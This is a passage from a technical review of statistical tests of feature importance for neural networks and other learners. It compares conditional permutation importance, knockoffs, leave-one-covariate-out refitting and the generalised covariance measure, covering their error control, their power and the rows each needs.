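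Yes/no inputs also violate the assumption. If the other inputs predict 0.9 for one patient, and that patient receives a residual of 0.8 from another, the new value is 1.7, which no patient can have. Borgonovo and colleagues show that shuffling residuals can still create points outside the distribution of the data. One of their remedies transforms the inputs to a normal scale before shuffling the residuals, which preserves each input's own distribution. Chamma and colleagues describe another option that seems better suited to yes/no inputs. It draws the new value from rows in the same leaf of the forest, so every new value occurs in the data. The software of Burk and colleagues offers several other samplers, including one based on the normal distribution and one based on trees.

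The test's error rate also depends on the quality of $\hat\nu_j$. Chamma and colleagues varied the depth of the trees in this forest. With a depth of 1 or 2, the test rejected too many null inputs, because such a forest predicts little and leaves most of the shared information in the residual. Deeper trees made the test conservative, probably because they partly memorise the input when the forest is fit on the same rows that are scored. The residuals are then too small, and the altered rows hardly differ from the originals. Chamma and colleagues choose the depth by two-fold cross-validation.

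### Why either model can be wrong

CPI depends on two fitted models, the network and the sampler, and neither will be exact. But for a null input, an error in one does little harm if the other is accurate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness, a term from causal inference.

Suppose the regression in the hospital example gets the slope wrong and predicts $x_2$ as $0.9x_1$ instead of $x_1$. A tenth of $x_1$ then stays in the residual and is shuffled with it. The expected score of $x_2$ rises from zero to 0.0032, a hundredth of the 0.32 under plain shuffling. With 1,000 scoring rows, the expected $z$ is about 0.6, compared with 8.3 for PermFIT. If the network had given $x_2$ a weight of zero, the score of $x_2$ would have been zero with any sampler.

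In a linear model with weight $\hat w_j$ on a null input, the expected score is approximately

$$2\,\hat w_j^2\; E\left[(\hat\nu_j(X_{-j}) - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\right].$$

The first factor measures the network's error, and the second measures the sampler's. Another term involves the errors in the other weights. It also contains both $\hat w_j$ and the sampler's error, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that it is of smaller order.

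The general theorem covers nonlinear models. A null input's score goes to zero if the sampler's distribution converges to the correct one, for any continuous model and any bounded, continuous loss. It also goes to zero with an arbitrary sampler if the model gradually stops responding to null inputs. Plain shuffling is the extreme case of an arbitrary sampler, so its scores for null inputs can also go to zero with enough training data.

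When the inputs are normal and a linear model is fitted by least squares on $n$ rows with $p$ inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared weight on a null input and the squared error of the sampler both shrink like $1/n$. If the model and the sampler are fitted on separate samples, the null input's expected score is therefore of order $1/n^2$, and about $2(p-1)\sigma^2/n^2$ when $n$ is much larger than $p$. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) instead refits the model without the input and compares the errors of the two models. These errors do not cancel, and the expected score of a null input is about $-\sigma^2/n$.

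With 100 inputs in blocks of ten, a correlation of 0.8 within blocks, 10,000 training rows and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the expected score of a null input is about 0.0007 for plain shuffling, −0.0001 for LOCO and 0.000002 for CPI. Plain shuffling keeps producing false positives as the data grow because its bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error, whereas CPI's bias shrinks faster and becomes negligible by comparison. Reyero Lobo and colleagues still object to the normal approximation for null inputs, for reasons the next section explains.

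They also tested double robustness on five real data sets, covering breast tumours, red wine, white wine, diabetes and Californian house prices. They added an artificial null input to each, built from the real inputs plus independent noise, and varied its correlation with the real inputs. CPI gave the null input a score of almost zero at every correlation and with every learner. Plain shuffling did too, except with neural networks at high correlation. So the sampler seems to be needed more for a multilayer perceptron than for the other learners.

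Double robustness applies only to null inputs. It does not protect the test's power, because if the network has failed to learn an active input's effect, that input will score low with any sampler.

### The earlier version with knockoffs

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, had already built a test of this kind using a measure they call the conditional predictive impact, also abbreviated CPI. They replace the input with a knockoff, an artificial copy generated without looking at the outcome, instead of shuffling residuals. Exchanging any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged, which is a demanding condition. The analyst then scores the trained model on the original and altered rows and applies a paired t-test to the differences in loss. For small samples, Watson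 and Wright use an exact test that randomly swaps the labels "original" and "knockoff" within each row.

They simulated 10,000 data sets, where other studies commonly use 100. Each had 1,000 rows and ten normal inputs, with a correlation of $0.5^k$ between inputs $k$ places apart. Coefficients rose from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the noise had variance 1. The test kept its type-I error rate at 5% with a linear model, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. Its power reached 100% in every setting except when they fitted the linear model to nonlinear data.

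The evidence is precise, but this was not a hard test of the error rate. Plain shuffling produces false positives mainly when a null input is highly correlated with a strong active one. Here the only null input is at the end of the chain, next to inputs with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2, and its correlation with the input whose coefficient is 0.9 is only about 0.002.

In another simulation, Watson and Wright used lasso regression, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, on 300 rows with 1,000 inputs, 60 of them active. They compared their test with the original knockoff filter, which selects inputs without computing p-values. Their test had more power when the inputs were independent, but less once the correlation between neighbouring inputs passed 0.5.

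Generating knockoffs can also be slow. It took about 49 hours for a data set of 13,064 genes. Chamma and colleagues add that even a small error in the distribution of the knockoffs can lead to large errors in the test. Watson and Wright themselves say that the test can lose its error control if the knockoffs are poorly constructed. Regressing one input on the others is easier, because it models only one input at a time.

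### Benchmarks with a neural network

The main evidence for CPI-DNN comes from three simulations by Chamma and colleagues. The first used 300 rows, 100 inputs and the nonlinear outcome from the PermFIT simulations. CPI-DNN held the 5% level at all four correlations from 0 to 0.8 and had power close to PermFIT's.

The second simulation, with a correlation of 0.8 and 100 to 1,000 rows, is the one in which PermFIT did not reliably hold its level. Of its 50 inputs, 20 are active, and the outcome takes five forms:

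- a yes/no outcome whose probability depends on a weighted sum of the inputs;
- a plain linear outcome;
- a linear outcome with negative values set to zero;
- a sum of products of pairs of inputs;
- a mixture of linear terms and products.

CPI-DNN kept to the 5% level in all five and ranked the inputs slightly better than PermFIT did. It also kept to the level in a larger run with 10,000 rows.

The third simulation compares nine methods on the same five outcomes with 1,000 rows, again measuring power at the uncorrected 5% cut-off. The table summarises how Chamma and colleagues describe the results.

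| Method | Learner | Held the 5% level in all scenarios | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI-DNN | Neural network | Yes | High |
| PermFIT | Neural network | No | High |
| Strobl's conditional shuffling | Random forest | No | High |
| CPI | Random forest | Yes | Low |
| Knockoff version of Watson and Wright | Random forest | Yes | Low |
| LOCO | Random forest | Yes | Low |
| Lazy VI, which approximates refitting | Neural network | No | Low |
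| Conditional randomization test with distillation | Sparse linear model | Yes | High only without interactions |
| Separate regression on each input | Linear model | No | High only without interactions |

CPI-DNN is the only method in the table with both a reliable error rate and high power throughout. But the methods differ in their learners as well as their tests. CPI has high power with a network but low power with a forest. The networks also predicted the outcome better than the other learners, especially when it contained interactions. LOCO's low power may therefore be due as much to its forest as to LOCO itself.

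In a fairer comparison in the supplement, Chamma and colleagues ran LOCO with their own neural network on 1,000 rows and 50 inputs at a correlation of 0.8. LOCO and CPI-DNN both controlled the type-I error rate and ranked the inputs well, but CPI-DNN was far faster because LOCO had to train a new network for every input.

These benchmarks measure false positives for each input separately at a threshold of 0.05, and do not include the FWER or the error rate at a Bonferroni threshold. In the supplement, the p-values of null inputs skew slightly high, which tends to make false positives less likely. All the inputs in the three simulations are normally distributed, so the sampler's main assumption always holds.

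### How many rows an active input needs

By leaving the shared part of an input in place, CPI also gives up part of the signal of an active input. A calculation for an ideal case shows how much this costs. Suppose the outcome is linear, the network has learned it exactly and the sampler is perfect. Input $j$ is normal with variance 1 and coefficient $b$, the noise is normal with variance $s^2$, and $t$ is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. With a single shuffle, the rise in squared error in one row is

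$$d = 2b\varepsilon(r - r') + b^2(r - r')^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the outcome, $r$ is the row's own residual and $r'$ is the one it receives. Both residuals have variance $t$, so $r - r'$ has variance $2t$. The mean of $d$ is therefore $2b^2t$ and its variance is $8b^2t(s^2 + b^2t)$. Dividing the mean by the standard error over $n$ rows gives

$$E[z] \approx \sqrt{\frac{n\,b^2t}{2\,(s^2 + b^2t)}}.$$

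An input has about a 50% chance of being detected when its expected $z$ equals the cut-off $c$. Solving for $n$ gives $n = 2c^2\left(1 + s^2/(b^2t)\right)$. The table uses $b = s = 1$ and $c = 3.35$, the Bonferroni cut-off for 124 inputs. The last column is for the average of very many shuffles, as in step 5. Averaging removes the randomness of $r'$ from each row, so the required $n$ becomes $c^2\left(\tfrac12 + s^2/(b^2t)\right)$.

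| Input | Unexplained share $t$ | Rows, one shuffle | Rows, many shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the others | 1 | 45 | 17 |
| In a block of ten with equal correlations of 0.8 | 0.22 | 124 | 56 |
| One of a pair correlated at 0.9 | 0.19 | 141 | 65 |
| Inside an autoregressive block at 0.9 | 0.105 | 236 | 113 |
| The accurate reading $x_1$ in the hospital example | 0.0099 | 2,289 | 1,139 |

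For a pair with correlation $r$, the unexplained share is $1 - r^2$. Inside an autoregressive block it is $(1-r^2)/(1+r^2)$, because an input has close neighbours on both sides. Raising the power from 50% to 80% takes roughly 1.6 times as many rows. The smallest numbers in the table are unreliable because the normal approximation is poor with 17 rows.

Plain shuffling of an active input corresponds to $t = 1$ whatever the correlation, which agrees with the formula of Bladen and colleagues for linear models. With one shuffle, it would need 45 scoring rows in every case in the table. Inside an autoregressive block at correlation 0.9, CPI therefore needs about five times as many scoring rows as plain shuffling, in exchange for better error control.

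The benchmarks barely show this loss of power because they use the uncorrected 5% cut-off of 1.645. In the simulation with 300 rows and a correlation of 0.8, the input that enters the outcome linearly has $b = s = 1$ and $t = 0.22$. If the network were perfect, the test would need only about 30 scoring rows to detect this input at that cut-off. Power there depends mostly on how well the network has learned the outcome. The loss from correlation matters more at the Bonferroni cut-off.

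The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) enters through $b^2/s^2$. Let $q$ be $b^2$ divided by the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. Then $b^2/s^2 = q \times \mathrm{SNR}$, and the formula becomes

$$E[z] \approx \sqrt{\frac{n\,q\,t\,\mathrm{SNR}}{2\,(1 + q\,t\,\mathrm{SNR})}}.$$

Only the product of $q$, $t$ and the SNR matters, so halving the SNR has the same effect as halving the unexplained share. If five active inputs with equal coefficients are independent of one another, $q$ is 0.2. At an SNR of 2 and with one shuffle, an active input that is also independent of the null inputs needs 79 rows, and one inside an autoregressive block at 0.9 needs 557. At an SNR of 1, these numbers rise to 135 and about 1,090. Even with no noise, a single shuffle gives an expected $z$ of $\sqrt{n/2}$, so at least 23 rows are necessary.

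Published SNR values follow different definitions. Paillard and colleagues use a ratio of variances, as the formula does. In their simulations with different outcome types, Chamma and colleagues use a ratio of standard deviations, so their SNR of 2 corresponds to 4 here. For the input inside the autoregressive block, using 4 instead of 2 reduces the number of rows from 557 to 290.

The mean score $2b^2t$ is also twice the accuracy an optimal model would lose without the input, because CPI replaces the residual with a wrong one instead of removing it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore halve the score to estimate effect size. Halving does not change $z$. They also study a version that averages the network's predictions over many redraws before computing the error. This version estimates the importance of active inputs slightly better, but in their simulations a single redraw gave the most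 powerful test.

### Brain and social data from the UK Biobank

Chamma and colleagues applied CPI-DNN and PermFIT to data from 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers. They predicted age, cognition, mood and habits such as smoking and sleep from brain scans and social variables. The two methods agreed on most of the social variables. They disagreed most about age, where PermFIT selected 66 brain inputs and CPI-DNN dropped 16 of them.

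The researchers attribute the 16 to correlations between brain measurements, which cause PermFIT to produce spurious findings. This is plausible, but the power formula allows another explanation. If a brain region carries information about age but its neighbours carry most of the same information, its $t$ is small and can easily fall below the threshold. Nobody knows which brain inputs are null, so we cannot tell from the data how many of the 16 were PermFIT's false positives and how many were real effects that CPI-DNN missed.

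The simulated outcomes on 671 real inputs from the same study are more informative because the active inputs are known. CPI-DNN and PermFIT both held the 5% level, but CPI-DNN had higher power and ranked the inputs better. The low correlations made this an easy case for both methods. When inputs are nearly copies of each other, the conditional importance of each is close to zero by definition. Chamma and colleagues see no remedy for this within CPI and suggest removing such duplicates beforehand or testing groups of inputs together.

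## Leaving an input out and refitting: why the usual test fails for irrelevant inputs

CPI keeps the trained network and changes one of its inputs. A more direct way to measure what an input adds is to train a second network without it and compare the errors of the two. Jing Lei and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). To test input $j$, the analyst

1. trains a full model $\hat\mu$ on all the inputs;
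2. trains a reduced model $\hat\mu_{-j}$ on the same rows and in the same way, but without input $j$;
3. computes, for each row that neither model has seen,
$$d_{ij} = \left(Y_i - \hat\mu_{-j}(X_{i,-j})\right)^2 - \left(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\right)^2;$$
4. divides the mean of the $d_{ij}$ by its standard error and reads a one-sided p-value from the standard normal distribution.

LOCO needs no conditional sampler, and neither model has to make predictions for artificial rows. However, it takes a lot of computation, because with 124 inputs and ten folds the analyst trains 1,250 networks. Step 4 is a more serious problem, because the normal approximation can fail for null inputs, the ones that matter for the error rate.

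### The total Sobol index

If both models were perfect, the LOCO score would estimate

$$\psi_j = E\left[\left(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j})\right)^2\right] - E\left[\left(Y - \mu(X)\right)^2\right] = E\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_{-j}$ are the true average outcomes given all the inputs and given all but input $j$. This is the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It is the accuracy that the best possible predictor loses when it no longer has input $j$, and it is zero for a null input. In a linear model it equals $b^2t$, where $b$ is the coefficient of the input and $t$ is the part of its variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. CPI estimates twice this amount.

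In the hospital example, the best predictor without the accurate reading $x_1$ has a mean squared error of 1.0099 instead of 1, so the index of $x_1$ is 0.0099. The index of $x_2$, the cheap machine's reading, is zero. The network computes $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and has an error of 1.0016, because its output includes some of the cheap machine's measurement error. A network retrained on $x_1$ alone has an error of about 1, so the LOCO score of $x_2$ is −0.0016. With 1,000 scoring rows, the $z$ for this null input is about −0.6, compared with 8.3 under PermFIT.

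### Why the normal approximation fails

For a null input the two true functions are the same, $\mu_{-j} = \mu$. Let $e$ be the error of the full model's prediction in a given row and $e'$ that of the reduced model, each measured against $\mu$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the noise in the outcome. Then

$$d = 2\varepsilon(e - e') + e'^2 - e^2.$$

As the training set grows, both models approach $\mu$, so $d$ goes to zero in every row. Its mean goes to zero, as it should, but so does its variance. By the standard theorem for LOCO, $\sqrt n(\hat\psi_j - \psi_j)$ approaches a normal distribution whose variance is that of $d$ for perfect models. For a null input that variance is zero, so the theorem implies only that $\sqrt n\,\hat\psi_j$ goes to zero and gives no distribution for computing a p-value. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti)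 states the theorem with this variance and then uses it to test the hypothesis that the importance is zero, the one case where it can't provide a p-value.

A shrinking variance would do no harm by itself, because dividing by the standard error cancels the scale of the $d_{ij}$. The test's validity depends on the ratio of the average of $e'^2 - e^2$, the gap between the two models' errors, to the standard error. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) call this the bias-sd-ratio in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*. If it does not go to zero, $z$ is not standard normal, however many rows there are.

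Ordinary least squares shows the effect in a mild form. With many more training rows than inputs, the $z$ of a null input behaves like

$$Z_1 - \tfrac12\,|Z_2|\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}},$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The second term is there because the full model has one useless coefficient to estimate, which makes it slightly worse than the reduced model. With equally large training and scoring sets, the test rejects about 2.4% of null inputs at the nominal 5% level. With an 80/20 split it rejects about 3.4%. Neither figure changes as the data grow. The second term disappears only when the scoring set is a vanishing fraction of the training set.

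So LOCO with least squares is safe, if a little conservative. The same isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because the gap can have either sign. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that two separate training runs can end in solutions of different quality for reasons unrelated to the missing input. Suppose the noise has variance 1, and the full network has a mean squared error of 0.02 around the true function while the reduced network, by bad luck in training, has 0.03. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, $d$ has mean 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The test then rejects this null input 17% of the time with 1,000 scoring rows and 72% of the time with 10,000.

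### The same gap in the argument for CPI

In 2023, Chamma and colleagues used the same normal approximation to justify the p-values of CPI. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that CPI has the same problem. As the network learns to ignore a null input, replacing that input's values changes the predictions less and less, and the variance of the score goes to zero. The 2023 argument does not cover this case, so it is incomplete for null inputs, whose error rate it is meant to control.

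The p-values may still be close to correct despite this incompleteness. With an exact conditional sampler, $d$ is symmetric around zero for a null input, so the two errors are equal on average, and $z$ can stay close to normal even as the variance shrinks. This may be why Chamma and colleagues found good calibration in their simulations. An estimated sampler leaves a small bias, which can matter when the standard error is also tiny. If the network ignores the input completely, $z$ is zero divided by zero. In their experiments with the uncorrected test, Reyero Lobo and colleagues keep the null hypothesis in that case.

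### Scoring the two models on different rows

The variance vanishes because both models' errors contain the same noise, which cancels in the difference. To avoid this, Williamson and colleagues estimate the full model's accuracy on one half of the data and the reduced model's accuracy on the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it does not cancel, and the difference has a positive variance and, if the models are accurate enough, a normal limit.

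But cancelling the noise also makes a paired comparison precise. Without that cancellation, with normal noise of variance $s^2$ and $n$ scoring rows in total, the standard error for a null input is about $2.8s^2/\sqrt n$ however good the models are. The number of rows needed to detect a weak input then grows like $1/\psi_j^2$ instead of $1/\psi_j$, so halving the input's importance $\psi_j$ quadruples the number of rows needed.

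### Adding noise to the differences

Dai and colleagues keep the paired comparison and add artificial noise to it. Their one-split test works for a single input or for a whole group. The analyst

1. splits the data into an estimation set and an inference set;
2. trains a full network on the estimation set, and a second network on a copy in which the tested inputs are replaced by a constant such as zero;
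3. computes the difference in loss for each row of the inference set;
4. adds $\rho$ times an independent standard normal number to each difference;
5. computes $z$ from the noisy differences.

A constant column carries no information, so step 2 amounts to leaving the inputs out. Step 4 keeps the standard deviation of the differences at $\rho$ or above. Suppose there are $n$ estimation rows and $m$ inference rows, and the gap between the two models' errors shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$. Then the bias-sd-ratio is of order $\sqrt m\,n^{-\gamma}$, which goes to zero as long as $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{2\gamma}$.

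Because $\gamma$ is unknown for a given network, Dai and colleagues offer two ways to choose the split. The log-ratio rule makes the inference set grow only with the logarithm of the estimation set, which meets the condition for every positive $\gamma$. This is very conservative in large datasets. In their illustration, the rule splits 2,000 rows evenly but uses only 1,664 of 100,000 rows for inference. The data-adaptive rule shuffles the tested inputs, which makes them null, and searches for the smallest training share and the smallest $\rho$ at which the test rejects no more often than it should. Shuffling also removes any correlation between the tested inputs and the others, so if that correlation is strong, the chosen settings may work less well on the original data.

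Their two-split test adds no noise and instead divides the inference set in two, which is essentially the repair of Williamson and colleagues.

### Widening the threshold

Verdinelli and Wasserman keep the score unchanged but raise the usual rejection threshold by $c/\sqrt n$, where $c$ is a constant. The score of a null input varies by much less than $1/\sqrt n$, so the type-I error rate tends to zero instead of 5%. This makes the test less powerful than it could be.

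According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, Verdinelli and Wasserman set $c$ to the standard error of the outcome. This puts $c$ in the outcome's units, while the score is in those units squared, so recording an outcome such as weight in grams instead of kilograms would make the correction a thousand times smaller relative to the score. Analysts who use this rule should standardise the outcome first.

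An ideal case shows how much data these repairs need. Both models are perfect, and the outcome is one normal input with coefficient 1 plus noise of variance 1. The table gives the number of scoring rows at which the input has a 50% chance of passing the Bonferroni cut-off for 124 inputs. For the test with added noise, $\rho$ is 1, the largest value that Dai and colleagues consider.

| Unexplained share $t$ | Usual $z$ | Added noise | Widened threshold | Separate halves |
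|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 79 | 93 | 224 |
| 0.22 | 225 | 453 | 457 | 2,280 |
| 0.19 | 259 | 570 | 554 | 3,000 |
| 0.105 | 450 | 1,470 | 1,200 | 9,050 |
| 0.0099 | 4,560 | 119,000 | 44,200 | 925,000 |

All the repairs are practical for an input that is independent of the others. For an input inside an autoregressive block with a correlation of 0.9 ($t = 0.105$), separate halves need twenty times as many data rows as the usual test. A smaller $\rho$ greatly reduces this number but gives weaker protection against bias. With $\rho = 0.1$, the case in the last row of the table would need about 5,700 data rows instead of 119,000.

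Even the usual LOCO test needs more rows than CPI. If CPI averages over many shuffles, it needs exactly a quarter of the number of rows listed in the second column, because its score is twice as large and has the same standard deviation.

### A smaller correction and a rank test

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose two repairs for CPI. The first replaces $c/\sqrt n$ with a term that shrinks faster, $c/n^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ below 2. They argue that a small margin should be enough because the expected CPI score of a null input in a linear model is of order $1/n^2$. Their proof uses Markov's inequality, which requires a nonnegative quantity, but a CPI score can be negative. The score of a null input also varies around its mean by an amount of order $1/n$, so any term that shrinks faster than $1/n$ soon becomes too small to make a difference.

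Their second repair seems much better. It applies a paired Wilcoxon test to the losses before and after a single redraw of the input. The analyst ranks the differences by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones and checks whether the sum is larger than chance would produce. If the sampler is exact, each difference for a null input is as likely to be positive as negative, so the p-value is valid for any number of rows, however small the differences.

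The rank test is somewhat less powerful than a $z$ test on the same single redraw. For a weak input in the ideal linear case, it needs a third more rows than the $z$ test, but still only two thirds as many as the usual LOCO test.

With an estimated sampler, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{reject a null input}) \le \alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total-variation distance between the estimated and the true conditional distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The proof measures it over all scoring rows jointly, so it grows with their number, and the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. Take a sampler that is a correct linear regression on 99 other inputs, fitted on $n_s$ rows. Over $n$ scoring rows, the error in the fitted coefficients alone gives a distance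 of about

$$2\Phi\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{99\,n/n_s}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $n_s = n$, this is above 0.999 and the bound rules out nothing. To bring it down to 0.01 with 200 scoring rows, the analyst would need about 32 million rows to fit the sampler. For a Bonferroni correction at 0.0004 even 0.01 would be far too large.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the test is sensitive to exactly the kind of error the sampler makes. The true error rate is probably much closer to the nominal one, because double robustness protects null inputs when the network gives them little weight. This argument depends on how the network behaves, so simulations are needed to check how well it holds.

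### Simulations of the corrected tests

Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared the corrections on 100 normally distributed inputs, where inputs $i$ and $j$ had a correlation of $0.6^{|i-j|}$. A quarter of the inputs were active, the outcome was linear with an SNR of 2, and all the models were linear. They ran the simulation 100 times and tested CPI with a single redraw and with predictions averaged over many redraws.

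| Test | Type-I error at the 5% level | Power |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Too high | Not meaningful |
| Extra term $c/n^2$ | Too high | Highest, but with too many false positives |
| Extra term $c/n$ | Controlled | Highest among valid tests, with CPI and a single redraw |
| LOCO on separate halves | Too high until the sample is large | Low |

Results at correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 were similar. The failure of separate halves is surprising, because using them was meant to make the test valid. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra variability and bias from splitting the data. With 100 inputs, a linear model fitted on a fraction of the rows can be very unstable, and the theory assumes that both models are already accurate.

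They attribute the power of the single redraw to double robustness, but part of the advantage would remain even with perfect models. Averaging the predictions over many redraws reproduces the LOCO score, which needs twice as many rows as a single redraw to detect a weak input.

A harder simulation used 50 inputs, a degree-three polynomial outcome with interactions, and gradient-boosted trees, with 30 repetitions. The $c/n$ term no longer kept the error rate at 5% when the standard error came from bootstrapping the scoring rows. With the $c/\sqrt n$ term, LOCO's error rate still slightly exceeded 5%, while CPI made no false rejections, which suggests that the term is far larger than CPI needs. The right size for the extra term seems to depend on the learner and the outcome, and an analyst with real data has no good way to find it.

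The Wilcoxon rank test needs no such term, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues tried it on the five real data sets to which they had added an artificial null input of varying correlation. For the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 measurements on each of 569 tumour samples, their learner combined several standard models. The uncorrected CPI and LOCO tests rejected the artificial input too often, while the tests with an extra term were so conservative that they selected none of the real measurements. CPI with the Wilcoxon test selected some real measurements at every correlation and controlled the error on the artificial input. The other four data sets and other learners gave similar results.

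This is the best evidence for the rank test, but the artificial input was an easy case. It was a function of the other inputs plus independent noise, which is exactly the form that residual shuffling assumes, so the sampler was unlikely to go wrong as it might with a yes/no input. Each data set also had only one input known to be null, so the results give the error rate for a single test, not the family-wise error rate. Some of the selected measurements may also be null.

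### Simulations of the one-split and two-split tests

Dai and colleagues generated outcomes from a neural network with 100 normally distributed inputs, the first five of them null. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of only 0.25. They tested the five null inputs as a group 1,000 times to measure the type-I error rate, and tested other groups 100 times each to measure power. The table gives their results for a group of active inputs from the middle of the list.

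| Test | Choice of split | Rows | Type-I error (%) | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-split | Data-adaptive | 2,000 | 4.3 | 79 |
| One-split | Data-adaptive | 6,000 | 5.0 | 99 |
| One-split | Data-adaptive | 10,000 | 4.9 | 100 |
| One-split | Log-ratio | 2,000 | 0.4 | 88 |
| One-split | Log-ratio | 6,000 | 0.4 | 100 |
| One-split | Log-ratio | 10,000 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Two-split | Data-adaptive | 2,000 | 5.0 | 26 |
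| Two-split | Data-adaptive | 6,000 | 3.5 | 51 |
| Two-split | Data-adaptive | 10,000 | 4.0 | 77 |
| Two-split | Log-ratio | 2,000 | 2.6 | 34 |
| Two-split | Log-ratio | 6,000 | 3.6 | 45 |
| Two-split | Log-ratio | 10,000 | 3.4 | 46 |

All the tests controlled the type I error rate at 5%. Adding noise was clearly better than splitting the inference set, as the calculation for the ideal case suggests. The two-split test with the log-ratio rule barely improved with more data, because almost all the extra rows went into training.

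Dai and colleagues recommend the data-adaptive rule as the more powerful one. It had more power for this group in the two-split test at 6,000 and 10,000 rows, but in the one-split test it was no better than the log-ratio rule, which also made far fewer false claims. On a group that mixed null and active inputs, the one-split test with 10,000 rows had 89% power under the adaptive rule, compared with 45% under the log-ratio rule.

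They also ran the one-split test without its added noise, fixing the training share at 20% and again testing null inputs.

| Test | 2,000 rows | 6,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-split, no added noise | 8.3% | 10.9% | 19.3% |
| One-split, noise with $\rho = 1$ | 5.7% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Two-split | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

This is the clearest demonstration that the usual LOCO test can fail with neural networks, and that more data can make the failure worse. The problem would probably be smaller in practice, because this experiment used four scoring rows for every training row, which made the networks poor and the standard errors small.

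Added noise cannot make up for a network that is too small. When the true function was a network with 64 units per layer and Dai and colleagues fitted one with 32, the one-split test had a type-I error rate of 6.7%. Combining the p-values of five random splits raised it to 14.0%. With 128 units per layer, the rates were 1.7% and 1.3%. A network that is too small has some error that more data cannot remove, so the condition behind the test fails. In practice nobody knows the size of the true function, so erring towards a larger network seems wise.

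Dai and colleagues also report error rates near 5% in runs with correlations up to 0.5, still well below the correlation of 0.8 at which PermFIT did worst.

An application to 11,709 photographs of faces shows how LOCO treats inputs that share information. It tested which regions of the face a network needs to recognise an expression. Masking the left eye gave a p-value of 0.16 and masking the right eye gave 0.36, but masking both gave 0.006. Either eye can substitute for the other, so an analyst who tested only single inputs would conclude that the eyes add nothing.

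### Minipatch ensembles

Some recent work tries to avoid the separate refits. A minipatch ensemble trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the rows and a random subset of the inputs, and averages their predictions. To score row $i$ without input $j$, the analyst averages only the small models whose training subsets included neither. This average serves as the reduced model, so no extra training is necessary, and every row is used for both training and scoring.

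Small random subsets often miss the few inputs that matter. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) therefore trains the ensemble in several rounds and samples an input more often if its LOCO score was high in the previous round. The paper proves that the resulting confidence intervals have the right coverage in large samples, even though the sampling depends on the same data.

They simulated 200 rows and 50 inputs and tested the fifth input at the 10% level. When its coefficient was zero, the method rejected less than 10% of the time. When the coefficient was small but not zero, the method rejected more often than both a uniform minipatch ensemble and ordinary LOCO with a single split. When the fifth input was active and had a correlation of 0.9 with a null input, the method was often the only one whose interval for the active input excluded zero.

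These results don't show that the method controls false claims about $H_j$. When Cheng and Zheng set the fifth coefficient to zero in the correlated version, both inputs of the pair were null, so the simulation never measured how often the method rejects a null input that closely tracks an active one. Their intervals also measure an input's importance to the fitted ensemble, which can be positive even when $H_j$ is true. In small models that happen to lack the active input, a null input that tracks it is a useful substitute, so a correct interval for the null input's importance can exclude zero.

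The variance can also still vanish. Their theorem requires the number of rows to be much larger than the inverse of the score's variance. For a null input that variance can be close to zero, so the theorem can require a very large number of rows.

### A statistic whose variance does not vanish

Another solution is to replace the difference in loss with the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters proposed in 2020. The GCM uses two regressions on the other inputs, one to predict the outcome and one to predict input $j$. It multiplies the two residuals in each row and tests whether the average product is zero. For a null input, the residuals are uncorrelated but each still varies, so their product has positive variance and the usual normal limit holds if both regressions are accurate enough.

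Zheng and Raskutti compared the efficiency of GCM and LOCO, measured by the standard deviation of each statistic relative to its mean. In a linear model with normal inputs, the number of rows LOCO needs, divided by the number GCM needs, is

$$\frac{4s^2/b^2 + 2t}{s^2/b^2 + 2t}.$$

This is always above 1 and approaches 4 for weak inputs. With $b = s = 1$ and two inputs correlated at 0.9, it is about 3.2. The comparison applies only to active inputs and gives no information about error rates.

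Zheng and Raskutti simulated 1,000 rows in which $X_2$ was irrelevant but correlated with the active input $X_1$, and fitted boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. With all three learners, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) produced more false discoveries than the generalised covariance measure (GCM) and was more sensitive to the correlation. GCM still found $X_1$ at every correlation up to 0.9. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 50 repetitions.

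GCM cannot detect some relevant inputs at any sample size. For example, if the outcome is $X^2$ plus noise and $X$ is symmetric around zero, the residuals are uncorrelated and GCM misses $X$. It also misses the product $x_dx_e$ in the nonlinear outcome that Mi et al., Chamma et al. and Paillard et al. all simulate, if the inputs are normal with mean zero. LOCO can detect both effects if the network has learned them. GCM also takes more computation than LOCO because it fits two models for every input.

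### Refitting without training

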